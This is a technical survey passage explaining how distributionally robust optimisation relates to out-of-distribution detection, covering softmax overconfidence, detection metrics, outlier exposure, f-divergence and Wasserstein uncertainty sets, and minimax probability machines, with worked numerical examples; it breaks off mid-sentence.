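# Distributionally Robust Learning and the Detection of Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Open Test Domains

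## Open test domains, outlier detectors and uncertainty sets

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs to a trained model that belong to none of the classes it learned. Ordinary training minimises the average error on the training data, while distributionally robust learning minimises the error on the worst distribution in a set drawn around those data. The hope in combining the two is that a model prepared for bad cases will also cope with unfamiliar inputs. Whether that hope is justified depends on which inputs can arrive at test time and which data the set surrounds.

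Take a classifier that sorts photographs into ten kinds of animal, and suppose that someone gives it a chest X-ray. The right response is a rejection, since the picture fits none of the ten, but an ordinary classifier has no such response available. For each class $k$ it computes a raw score $f_k(x)$, and its last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_\theta(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

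Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The ten probabilities sum to one and all belong to animals, so the model labels the X-ray as an animal, such as a cat or a frog, possibly with high probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, which gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in the formula, which turns a small difference in raw score into a large difference in probability.

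### Closed and open test domains

In a closed test domain, every input comes from classes and regions of input space that the training data cover. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe the strictest version, which most machine learning assumes, where the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. A looser version allows the distribution to shift, even a great deal, within its support, which is the region of input space where it places its probability. For example, if the animal classifier learned from equal numbers of cats and horses and is then used at a stable, the proportions change, but every picture is still of a kind that the training set contains.

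An open test domain lacks that limit. Inputs of unseen classes or from unseen regions may arrive alongside the familiar ones, and nobody has a list of them beforehand. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, explain the resulting errors geometrically. The boundaries of a conventional classifier give the known classes more room than their examples fill, so an unknown input that lands in the spare room gets a known label. They also adjust an earlier measure of how open a test is:

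$$O = 1-\sqrt{\frac{2N_{\text{train}}}{N_{\text{train}}+N_{\text{test}}}}$$

$N_{\text{train}}$ is the number of classes in training and $N_{\text{test}}$ is the number at test time, including the known ones. If the same ten classes appear in both, the openness is zero. If twenty new classes are added at test time, it rises to about 0.29. The measure depends only on the number of classes, not on how different the new ones are from the known ones. Adding a class of foxes or a class of X-rays therefore makes the animal classifier's task equally open, though foxes are surely harder to detect.

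A classifier should respond differently to inputs from unseen regions and inputs from unseen classes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a classifier of dogs and cats that learned from pictures of dogs on grass. A dog in a raincoat against a dark background is a covariate shift, because the input looks different but the classifier should still label it "dog". A fox is a semantic shift, because none of the available labels is correct. Yang and colleagues note that research on detection mostly concerns semantic shift, with exceptions such as medical imaging, where a cautious designer may want to reject anything unlike the training data. Below, "unknown inputs" are those that belong to none of the training classes and come from a distribution absent from training, such as the fox or an X-ray.

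### Neighbouring tasks with similar names

Several fields study how to recognize unfamiliar data, and their vocabularies overlap. Novelty detection determines only whether a test input belongs to any training category. For the animal classifier, that would mean separating animals of the ten kinds from everything else, without naming the animal. An open-set recognition system must reject inputs from outside the training categories and also classify the rest correctly.

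Out-of-distribution detection, as most researchers now practise it, has the same two requirements as open-set recognition, and Yang and colleagues treat the two as one problem studied under different conventions. An open-set benchmark usually splits a single dataset by class, for instance by training on six of the ten digits and testing on all ten. An out-of-distribution benchmark takes its unknown inputs from other datasets. Open-set researchers also discourage extra training data, whereas out-of-distribution researchers often rely on surrogate outliers, which are auxiliary data that stand in for unknown inputs during training.

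Geng and colleagues point out that classification with a reject option still assumes a closed domain. It lets an animal classifier decline to classify a blurred photograph that could be a cat or a dog, but it isn't designed to detect inputs from outside that domain, such as an X-ray.

Outlier detection, which Yang and colleagues define as the search for bad points inside a dataset, differs more from out-of-distribution detection. All the observations are available from the start, and the aim is to find the few that do not belong, such as an X-ray misfiled among animal photographs. Much of the robust-optimisation literature uses "outlier" in this sense. In *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (2023), Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee design a method to keep corrupted points from distorting the model when an adversary may have corrupted a fixed fraction of the data. In *A Robust Learning Algorithm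 for Regression Models Using Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2017), an outlier is a data point whose response lies too far from the fitted regression plane, relative to the estimated noise. Success with either kind of outlier is weak evidence that an animal classifier will reject an X-ray at test time.

### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

Nearly all detectors reduce an input to a single number. A score $s(x)$ is high for inputs that look known and low for the others, and a threshold $\tau$ turns it into a decision: accept $x$ if $s(x)\ge\tau$, otherwise reject it. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score in common use, the maximum softmax score, which is the largest of the class probabilities:

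$$s(x)=\max_k\, p_\theta(k\mid x)$$

The probability is a poor measure of confidence, but it works fairly well for detection, which depends only on the order of the scores. In the same experiment that gave 91% on random noise, a randomly chosen real digit scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image 90% of the time.

A detector can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a known input that it rejects, and a miss is an unknown input that it accepts. Suppose that twenty animal photographs and five X-rays pass through the classifier. Seventeen photographs have maximum softmax scores of 0.80 or more, and the other three score 0.70, 0.62 and 0.40. The X-rays score 0.75, 0.65, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.30. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other:

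| Accept at or above | False alarms among 20 photographs | Misses among 5 X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.62 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 3 | 0 |

Plain accuracy is a bad summary of such a table, because it depends on how common the unknown inputs are. If one input in a thousand is unknown, a detector that accepts everything is right 99.9% of the time.

Researchers therefore report two other figures. One is FPR95, the share of unknown inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of known inputs. A lower FPR95 is better. In the example, 95% of the photographs is nineteen, which puts the threshold at 0.62. The detector also accepts two of the five X-rays at that threshold, so its FPR95 is 40%.

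AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random known input scores higher than a random unknown one. It doesn't depend on a threshold. In the example, twenty photographs and five X-rays form 100 pairs. The two lowest-scoring X-rays score below all twenty photographs, and the other three score below nineteen, eighteen and seventeen. The photograph therefore scores higher in 94 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 94%. Random scoring would give 50%.

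Some papers instead compute FPR95 by fixing the share of outliers caught at 95% and measuring the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged. Catching at least 95% of five X-rays means catching all five, which also flags three of the twenty photographs, so the same detector has an "FPR95" of 15% instead of 40%. FPR95 figures from papers with different conventions are therefore not comparable. AUROC doesn't have this problem because it stays the same when the two groups exchange roles.

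Under any convention, FPR95 and AUROC require a sample of unknown inputs, so each describes a detector together with a particular test set. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a part-of-speech tagger on newspaper text and measured an AUROC of 80% when the unfamiliar text came from Twitter, but 61% when it came from weblogs, which read more like newspapers. A detector has no single FPR95 or AUROC for an open test domain as a whole, because both depend on which unknown inputs turn up.

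### Outlier exposure

The maximum softmax score works with a classifier that learned nothing about rejection. An obvious improvement is to show the classifier some pictures that are not animals and train it to be unsure about them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, made this into a standard method. Write $P_{\text{in}}$ for the distribution of known data, $P_{\text{sur}}$ for that of the surrogate outliers and $K$ for the number of classes. Outlier exposure minimises

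$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{in}}}\,\ell_{\text{CE}}(\theta;x,y)\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim P_{\text{sur}}}\,\ell_{\text{OE}}(\theta;x')$$

with the two losses

$$\ell_{\text{CE}}(\theta;x,y)=-\log p_\theta(y\mid x),\qquad \ell_{\text{OE}}(\theta;x')=-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_\theta(k\mid x').$$

The first loss is the usual cross-entropy, which is low when the correct class gets a high probability. The second is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction, which is smallest when all classes are equally probable. With ten classes, this second loss is 4.15 for an outlier given 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others, compared with 2.30 for a flat prediction, so training discourages confident predictions on outliers. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two losses. Hendrycks and colleagues set it to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, low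 enough to leave classification accuracy almost unchanged.

For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using miscellaneous web images as surrogate outliers raised average AUROC over several kinds of unknown input from 89.3% to 97.8%. With the detector set to catch 95% of outliers, the false alarm rate fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. Some of the learning also carried over to quite different material. A classifier of house numbers exposed to natural photographs became able to reject emojis.

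The choice of surrogates matters. When Hendrycks and colleagues tried ordinary images distorted with noise, the network memorised the look of the noise and became no better at detecting anything else. They also removed from the surrogates any images that overlapped with the tests. Brignac and Mahalanobis (2024), in *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition*, instead used half of the unknown classes in each dataset as surrogates for their own detector. Those surrogates are much closer to the test inputs than any a deployed system could be sure of having. The objective above encourages low confidence only on $P_{\text{sur}}$, which may be far from the distribution of X-rays.

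### Worst-case training and its uncertainty sets

Distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, addresses gaps of this kind between the data at hand and the data to come. It replaces an average over one distribution with the worst average over many:

$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{Q\in\,\mathcal{U}_\rho(P)}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\,\ell(\theta;z)$$

Here $z$ is a training example, $\ell$ is a loss and $\mathcal{U}_\rho(P)$ is the uncertainty set (many authors write "ambiguity set"), which contains every distribution $Q$ within a radius $\rho$ of the central distribution $P$. For each setting of the parameters, the supremum is the model's worst loss over the distributions in the set, and minimising over the parameters keeps this worst loss low. With a radius of zero, the set usually contains only $P$ and the objective is that of ordinary training.

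Everything then hangs on what "within $\rho$" means, and two definitions dominate. An f-divergence ball consists of reweighted versions of the centre. Its distance is

$$D_\varphi(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}(z)\right)\le\rho$$

where the ratio $dQ/dP$ is the factor by which $Q$ raises or lowers the weight of $z$, and $\varphi$ is a convex function, zero at one, that charges for departures from equal weight. Suppose the centre is four photographs of weight 0.25 each, three with a loss of 0.2 and one hard case with a loss of 2.2. The average loss is 0.7. With the chi-squared penalty $\varphi(t)=(t-1)^2$ and a radius of 0.12, the worst member of the ball gives the hard photograph a weight of 0.40 and the others 0.20 each, and the loss becomes 1.0. Training against that mixture forces the model to attend to its hard case. But the ball contains the same four photographs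 however large the radius, so it has no way to include a picture that was missing from the start.

A Wasserstein ball moves probability through input space. Its distance is the cheapest way to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W_c(Q,P)=\inf_{\pi\in\Pi(Q,P)}\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\,c(z,z')\le\rho$$

The cost $c(z,z')$ is the distance between two points, and $\Pi(Q,P)$ is the set of transport plans, the joint distributions that match up the probability in $Q$ with the probability in $P$. Since the limit applies to the average distance, one can move many points a little or a few points further. With the four photographs and a radius of 0.5, one may shift every photograph by half a unit or only one photograph by two units. Either way, the ball contains distributions that include pictures nobody collected. How useful these pictures are depends on the cost function, because a one-unit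 change in raw pixels may be unnoticeable to a person, while a one-unit change in a network's internal features may turn a cat into something else. A dual form of the problem makes the search over all such distributions easier by reducing it to a search for bad individual points.

### Two choices of centre

The formula for DRO leaves the centre $P$ open, and for detection there are two candidates. The more traditional choice is the known data. Nietert and colleagues describe the Wasserstein version in general as a ball around the observed data distribution, and for the animal classifier that gives

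$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{Q\in\,\mathcal{U}_\rho(P_{\text{in}})}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,\ell_{\text{CE}}(\theta;x,y).$$

The alternative is to train on the known data as usual and take the worst case over the outliers. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, put a Wasserstein ball around the surrogates:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{in}}}\,\ell_{\text{CE}}(\theta;x,y)\;+\;\lambda\sup_{Q\in\,\mathcal{U}_\rho(P_{\text{sur}})}\;\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim Q}\,\ell_{\text{OE}}(\theta;x').$$

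A larger radius has opposite effects depending on whether the ball is centred on the known data or on the surrogates. Around the known data, if the transport leaves labels unchanged, the model is trained to predict "cat" confidently on inputs further and further from any real photograph. If the ball grows until it reaches the X-rays, the model is trained to give them confident animal labels, so the detector misses them. Around the surrogates, the model is trained to give flat predictions on the moved inputs. A larger ball then helps with X-rays until it reaches photographs of cats, where the two terms of the objective conflict and false alarms become likely. DRO could therefore help or hurt detection depending on the centre, or on the radius around the same centre.

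Published work has centred the uncertainty set on both surrogate outliers and known data. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation*, compared their own method with chi-squared and Wasserstein forms of DRO that varied the distribution of surrogate outliers. Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Empirical Support*, start from the known data and define the set with a smoothed relative of the Wasserstein distance. They use the set's geometry to find weakly supported places at the edge of the known data, and generate artificial outliers there. They note that their algorithm borrows its selection rule from DRO but does not itself solve a worst-case training problem.

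Researchers have taken at least five positions on what distributionally robust learning can achieve in an open test domain. Some hold that robust optimisation is confined to the regions its data cover, because reweighting existing examples never adds new ones. Others apply robustness to a description of the known data and reject inputs that fall outside it. A third group favours a Wasserstein ball around surrogate outliers, arguing that a model which copes with everything near the surrogates will also cope with more of the unknown inputs. A fourth doubts that such a ball reaches far enough and prefers to generate new outliers well beyond the surrogate data. A fifth position, from learning theory, is that no training method can guarantee that a detector will work against every unknown distribution without assumptions about the unknown.

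## The case that reweighting training data cannot cover new regions

Some researchers regard distributionally robust optimisation as a tool for closed test domains only. Their argument starts from the density ratio $dQ/dP$ in the definition of an f-divergence ball. A distribution $Q$ has such a ratio only if it is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, which means that $Q$ gives zero probability to every region where $P$ does. For a region $A$ of input space,

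$$Q(A)=\int_A \frac{dQ}{dP}\,dP,\qquad\text{so}\quad P(A)=0\;\Rightarrow\;Q(A)=0.$$

This is why, in the earlier example with four photographs, no radius was large enough to add a missing picture. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) notes that a large enough ball contains every distribution that is absolutely continuous with respect to its centre. Increasing the radius further adds no new distributions.

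Papers on Wasserstein methods often cite this limit as a reason to avoid f-divergences. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (2022) treats avoiding the limit as the crucial advantage of a Wasserstein ball, and *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (2020) calls divergence-based neighbourhoods very restrictive for the same reason.

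### An example with three groups

Suppose the animal classifier trains on three equally common groups of surrogate outliers: textures, street scenes and foxes. The outlier-exposure loss, measured from its lowest attainable value, is zero for a uniform prediction. Suppose it averages 0.1 for textures, 0.2 for street scenes and 0.9 for foxes, so the ordinary mean is 0.4.

Now take the worst case, with the rule that no group's weight may more than double. (This is an f-divergence ball whose penalty $\varphi$ is zero up to a ratio of two and infinite beyond it.) The worst choice doubles the weight of the foxes to two thirds, leaves the street scenes at one third and drops the textures:

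$$\tfrac23(0.9)+\tfrac13(0.2)+0(0.1)\approx 0.67$$

A looser cap shifts still more weight to the foxes, until they have all of it:

| Largest allowed ratio | Textures | Street scenes | Foxes | X-rays | Worst-case mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |

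The X-rays are a fourth group, absent from training. Suppose the classifier confidently labels them as frogs and their loss is 3.0, far higher than the foxes' loss. Their weight is still zero in every row because any multiple of zero is zero, so the worst-case mean would be the same even if their loss were 300.

Reweighting can help a rare group a great deal, but only if the group has at least one example. If one surrogate in a thousand were an X-ray, a cap of two would raise the X-rays' weight only to 0.002, while a cap of 1,000 would let them make up the whole average.

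### What follows from zero weight

The restriction is tighter in practice because the centre of the ball is a finite sample. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) points out that a ball based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for which $\varphi(t)=t\log t$, excludes every continuous distribution if its centre is discrete. Every distribution in such a ball gives zero probability to a new photograph of a cat, just as it does to an X-ray.

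A model can still classify an input correctly when that input has zero weight, as classifiers often do with new photographs of cats. The worst-case objective does not constrain the model on such inputs, so its behaviour there depends on how the network generalises, as it does after ordinary training. Outlier exposure generalises to some new material without a worst-case objective. For example, the house-number classifier learned to reject emojis by training on natural photographs as outliers. Reweighting the photographs may improve or worsen this generalisation, but it does not add emojis to the training data. The argument is therefore defensible as a claim about guarantees, namely that a low worst-case loss over an f-divergence ball implies nothing about the loss on inputs outside the support.

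*Data-Driven Two-Stage Conic Optimization with Zero-One Uncertainties* (Subramanyam, El Tonbari and Kim, 2020) studies networks such as power grids, whose components fail so rarely that most combinations of failures never appear in the historical record. If the record contains only days without a failure, all its probability sits on one outcome, and the same must be true of any distribution that is absolutely continuous with respect to the record's distribution. The ball then contains a single distribution at any radius, and robust planning reduces to ordinary planning, which does poorly in this setting. In a small example with three nodes that could fail, ordinary planning needed at least 1,000 observations to come within 5% of the best solution.

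Total variation, the f-divergence with $\varphi(t)=\tfrac12|t-1|$, is a partial exception because its penalty for probability outside the support of $P$ is finite, whereas the Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared penalties are infinite. Unless one imposes absolute continuity separately, a distribution in a total-variation ball of radius $\rho$ can place up to $\rho$ of its probability on unseen inputs. But total variation does not account for the distance between inputs. Subramanyam and colleagues explain that the worst distribution in such a ball puts probability only on the training samples and the single worst outcome, which in their case is the failure of the entire network. In their three-node example, planning for that outcome did no better than ordinary planning at any radius, and sometimes did worse. For outlier exposure, the single worst input is whichever one the classifier labels most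 confidently. That input may well be a clear photograph of a cat, and training the model to be unsure about it would cause false alarms.

### Reweighting may not change the classifier either

The support limit leaves open whether reweighting helps inside the support. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) studied this for classification in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, using an f-divergence ball around the known data. They proved three theorems suggesting that the robust objective often aims at the same classifier as ordinary training, although they had expected it to yield a different one.

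One theorem concerns the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Let $R(\theta)$ be the ordinary error rate and $R_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$ the worst error rate over the ball. For any two parameter settings with $R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1)<1$,

$$R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1)<R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)\iff R(\theta_1)<R(\theta_2).$$

The two risks therefore rank classifiers identically, except that once the robust risk reaches 1, it is also 1 for every classifier with an equal or higher ordinary error. The theorem holds for any type of model, and for a finite sample as well as the full distribution.

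The proof rests on the fact that all errors cost the same. The worst-case weights have no reason to favour one error over another, so the robust risk depends on the model only through its error rate. For the chi-squared penalty, one can work out the relation exactly:

$$R_{\text{adv}}=R+\sqrt{\rho\,R(1-R)},\qquad R\le\frac{1}{1+\rho}$$

With a radius of 0.25, a classifier that mislabels 10% of photographs has a robust risk of 25%, and one that mislabels 20% has a robust risk of 40%. These risks are the same even if the first classifier's errors all fall on black cats and the second's are spread evenly over the animals.

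Networks are trained on substitutes for the 0-1 loss, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Another theorem covers substitutes that are classification-calibrated, such as cross-entropy. Minimising such a loss over all possible functions yields the Bayes classifier, which picks the most probable label for each input. The theorem requires strong conditions. The model must be free to represent any measurable function, the training distribution must be known exactly, and $\varphi$ must be differentiable. The loss must also treat the classes symmetrically or, with two classes, depend only on the margin, which is the label (+1 or −1) times the output. Then every solution of the robust problem agrees with the Bayes classifier of the *training* distribution wherever the worst-case distribution places probability, and at least one solution agrees with it wherever the training distribution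 places probability.

To see why, suppose that "cat" is more probable than "dog" for some input in the training distribution, but the robust classifier predicts "dog". That prediction could be optimal only if the worst-case weights made "dog" more probable. But the classifier has a lower loss on "dog", the label it predicts, so moving some weight back to "cat" would raise the loss without leaving the ball. The original weights were therefore not the worst case.

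The remaining theorem is closer to practice, as it allows finite data and any model that one can differentiate with respect to its parameters, including a deep network. It requires a differentiable loss and a single real-valued output $\hat y$, which suits a classifier of cats against dogs but not one with ten classes. It states that any stationary point of the robust objective, where the gradient vanishes, is also a stationary point of ordinary training with some steeper loss, defined by

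$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{steep}}}{\partial \hat y}=h(\ell)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat y}$$

where $h$ is non-negative, non-constant and never decreases as the loss rises. The function $h$ does the work of the worst-case weights, which are larger for examples with larger losses. If the original loss is convex, calibrated and a function of the margin, the steeper loss is usually calibrated too, and always is for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Training with it still aims at the classifier that suits the training distribution, but is more sensitive to corrupted or mislabelled points.

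Hu and colleagues also compared the methods on eight datasets, using linear classifiers and a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.5. Robust training raised the ordinary error on all eight, for instance from 10.0% to 11.5% on handwritten digits and from 25.2% to 30.8% on satellite images. They also measured the error under the least favourable shift in class proportions. Robust training reduced this error on only two of the eight datasets, and on the satellite images it raised it from 39.5% to 47.9%.

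Their remedy was to give all examples in a user-specified group the same weight and let weights vary only between groups. The proofs need each example's weight to vary freely, so the theorems do not apply to this version. This version also had a larger effect. On a dataset of letters, it cut the error under the worst class proportions from 36.6% to 22.5%, but raised the ordinary error from 14.3% to 19.3%. The example with textures, street scenes and foxes also reweights whole groups, so the theorems give no reason to think that reweighting would be pointless there. The support limit still applies, because a group with no examples has no weight to raise.

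### From labels to detection scores

The theorems concern which label a classifier ranks highest, but a detector such as the maximum softmax score depends on the probability assigned to that label. Two classifiers can predict the same label for every input and still rank the inputs quite differently by confidence.

The ranking theorem also applies to detection, because its proof needs only losses of 0 and 1. At a fixed threshold, a detector's loss is 1 for each surrogate outlier it accepts and 0 for each one it rejects. When every surrogate's weight is free to change, the worst-case miss rate over an f-divergence ball ranks detectors in the same order as the ordinary miss rate on the surrogates, as long as the worst-case rate stays below 1. Choosing a detector by its worst-case rate therefore gives the same result as choosing by its ordinary rate.

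Confidence is another matter. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{sur}}(x)$ be the densities of known data and surrogate outliers, and suppose again that the model can represent any function. Minimising the outlier-exposure objective separately at each input gives

$$p_\theta(k\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(k\mid x)+\lambda\,p_{\text{sur}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda\,p_{\text{sur}}(x)}.$$

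Suppose known and surrogate data overlap at an input, with $\lambda p_{\text{sur}}(x)=p_{\text{in}}(x)$, and every known example there is a cat. With ten classes, the model gives "cat" a probability of $(1+0.1)/2=0.55$. If reweighting doubles the surrogate density at that point, the probability falls to $(1+0.2)/3=0.40$. The predicted label is still "cat", but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 now rejects the input. The work of Hu and colleagues therefore does not prove that reweighting surrogates leaves detection unchanged.

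Away from the overlap, a texture that resembles no animal has $p_{\text{in}}(x) = 0$, so the formula gives every class probability $1/K$ whatever weight the texture receives. For an X-ray that appears in neither dataset, both densities are zero and the formula becomes $0/0$, so the objective does not determine the prediction, with or without reweighting. Real networks cannot represent every function, so changing the weight in one place affects predictions elsewhere, but the f-divergence ball does not control the direction of that effect.

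### Which uncertainty sets are closed

Wang and colleagues applied the support argument to detection in their paper on implicit outlier transformation, a method that perturbs a model's parameters to imitate new kinds of outlier. They place DRO in a "close-world setting", where it aims for even performance across the data within the surrogates' support. They accept that it can excel there but argue that it fails on unknown inputs from outside that support. Their derivation is sound for f-divergence balls, where searching for the worst distribution means searching for the worst weights on existing surrogates. Using DRO this way in effect assumes that future outliers will come from the same support. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some robust methods consider distributions beyond it, but note that these methods need several training domains, which are not normally available in detection.

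In discussing their experiments, however, they apply the same description to Wasserstein DRO. The mathematics doesn't support this, because a Wasserstein ball allows probability to move to new outcomes instead of only reweighting existing ones. As Subramanyam and colleagues state, a ball of any positive radius contains distributions that give some probability to any outcome at a finite distance. Suppose an X-ray lies 100 units from every surrogate and the radius is 0.5. Moving 0.5% of the probability onto the X-ray produces a distribution at a distance of $0.005\times100=0.5$, which is just within the limit.

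Later in 2023, Wang and colleagues, a team that included several of the same authors, made a narrower claim in their paper on augmented distributions. They attribute the same-support restriction only to balls based on f-divergences, and give it as a reason to put a Wasserstein ball around the surrogates instead. The mathematics supports this narrower claim, with the exception already noted for total variation.

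The broader claim is easier to understand in light of the procedure behind it. Since the exact Wasserstein problem is intractable, Wang and colleagues used an approximation in the earlier paper that replaces the worst case with

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim P_{\text{sur}}}\Big[\ell_{\text{OE}}(\theta;x')+\big\|\nabla_{x'}\ell_{\text{OE}}(\theta;x')\big\|\Big].$$

The extra term penalises a loss that changes steeply around a surrogate. This adds information about the immediate neighbourhood, but the computer still evaluates the loss and its gradient only at surrogates. Some distributions in the ball include a distant X-ray, yet this procedure never generates anything like it. "Closed" therefore reasonably describes the approximation, though not the uncertainty set. The case for Wasserstein training depends on whether a more faithful search through the ball reaches useful outliers.

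### Stressing the hard outliers

Reweighting may still be worthwhile if the surrogates that a model handles badly are also the most informative ones. The chi-squared version that Wang and colleagues tested makes this emphasis explicit. It replaces the average outlier loss with

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim P_{\text{sur}}}\max\{\ell_{\text{OE}}(\theta;x')-\eta,\,0\}^2$$

where $\eta$ is a cut-off that the user sets. Surrogates with losses below the cut-off have no influence, and the influence of the others on the gradient grows in proportion to the excess. If every image in the earlier example has its group's average loss and the cut-off is 0.1, the textures drop out, the street scenes have an excess of 0.1 and the foxes one of 0.8. The foxes therefore count eight times as heavily as the street scenes, where in ordinary outlier exposure the two count equally.

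There is some reason to want this, because foxes resemble the known animals, so learning to be unsure about them should place the boundary closer to the known data than learning to be unsure about textures would. *RODEO* (2024) reports that how well outlier exposure performs depends strongly on how far the surrogates are from the known data, and argues for outliers that are near the known data, diverse and still distinguishable from them. This is indirect support at best, because the method in *RODEO* generates new outliers with a diffusion model, an image generator, and trains a detector to withstand adversarial perturbations, whereas reweighting can only favour near outliers that the surrogate data already contain. In the test by Wang and colleagues, chi-squared weighting improved on plain outlier exposure by AUROC but not by FPR95.

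A high loss also does not always indicate a useful outlier. If cats are a known class and a few cat photographs slip into the surrogate data, a good classifier will label them as cats with high confidence, which gives them some of the highest outlier losses. Worst-case weighting then concentrates on these images and lowers the model's confidence on real cats. Hu and colleagues warn of the same problem in ordinary classification and suspect that it explains the poor results of robust training in their experiments. Removing known classes from the surrogate data therefore matters more under reweighting than under a plain average, where a few cat photographs would have little influence.

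With clean surrogates, the benefit could extend beyond the images in the set. A classifier trained to give foxes low confidence may also give jackals low confidence, even if the surrogates include no jackals, because its internal features for the two are similar. Reweighting can strengthen this effect, and a test set full of fox-like animals would show an improvement. The same training might not help with X-rays, and could even make the classifier worse at rejecting them if the extra weight on foxes leaves less for textures and street scenes that resemble X-rays more closely.

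## The case for robust descriptions of the known data

Reweighting can only emphasise surrogate outliers that someone has already collected. Another kind of detector needs no surrogates, because it describes a region that contains most of the known data and rejects any input outside it. A detector for animal photographs can therefore be built without pictures of foxes, textures or X-rays. A finite sample leaves the distribution of known data uncertain. Robust optimisation accounts for this by requiring the region to contain the required share of known inputs under every distribution in an uncertainty set.

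### The minimax probability machine

Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and Jordan (2002), in *Robust Novelty Detection with Single-Class MPM*, proposed an early method of this kind, the single-class minimax probability machine. It uses only the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the known data, and its uncertainty set contains all distributions with that mean and covariance. Many of them place probability far from any training example, so the support limit of f-divergence balls does not apply.

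The machine gives each input a score $a^\top x$, a weighted sum of its features, and accepts the input if the score is at least $b$. The accepted region is therefore a half-space. It holds at least a share $\alpha$ of the known data under every distribution in the set exactly when

$$a^\top\mu-b\;\ge\;\kappa\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma a},\qquad \kappa=\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}}.$$

Here $a^\top\mu$ is the mean score of known inputs and $\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma a}$ is the standard deviation of their scores. The threshold must lie at least $\kappa$ standard deviations below the mean. This follows from the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, by which the probability of falling $t$ or more standard deviations below the mean is at most $1/(1+t^2)$ for any distribution. Setting that bound equal to $1-\alpha$ gives $t=\kappa$.

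Many half-spaces meet the condition, and Lanckriet and colleagues want a tight one. They choose the half-space that lies furthest from the origin, measuring distance in standard deviations of the score:

$$\max_{a,b}\;\frac{b}{\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma a}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad a^\top\mu-b\ge\kappa\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma a}$$

The solution has weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ and a threshold $\kappa$ standard deviations below the average score. If the origin lies within $\kappa$ standard deviations of the mean, no half-space that excludes the origin can satisfy the condition, and the user has to choose a smaller $\alpha$.

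The origin is an arbitrary reference point for raw pixels, but it makes more sense after a kernel has mapped the inputs into another space. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are, and the Gaussian kernel falls from one for identical inputs towards zero for distant ones. The score then becomes a weighted sum of an input's similarities to the training examples. An X-ray unlike any training photograph has similarities close to zero, so its score is also close to zero and falls below any threshold well above zero. The kernel is enough to reject such distant inputs without the worst-case analysis, which matters for inputs nearer the boundary.

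### What the guarantee costs

If the known data were Gaussian, a much closer threshold would do. Kwok, Tsang and Zurada (2007), in *A Class of Single-Class Minimax Probability Machines for Novelty Detection*, note that the only change to the method is to replace $\kappa$ with the corresponding quantile of the normal distribution. The gap widens as the promised share approaches one:

| Share of known data to keep | Standard deviations, any distribution | Standard deviations, Gaussian |
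|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.00 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 3.00 | 1.28 |
| 95% | 4.36 | 1.64 |
| 99% | 9.95 | 2.33 |

Suppose animal photographs have an average score of 20 with a standard deviation of 1. To keep 95% of them, the Gaussian threshold is 18.4 and the distribution-free threshold is 15.6. An X-ray that scores 17 is caught with the Gaussian threshold but missed with the distribution-free one. If the scores are Gaussian, the lower threshold causes about one false alarm in 150,000 photographs, although the designer was willing to accept one in twenty. The distribution that requires such a low threshold is strange, with 5% of the photographs exactly 4.36 standard deviations below the mean and the other 95% at a single point 0.23 standard deviations above it.

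An ellipse around the mean shows the same effect. Define the distance of an input from the mean by

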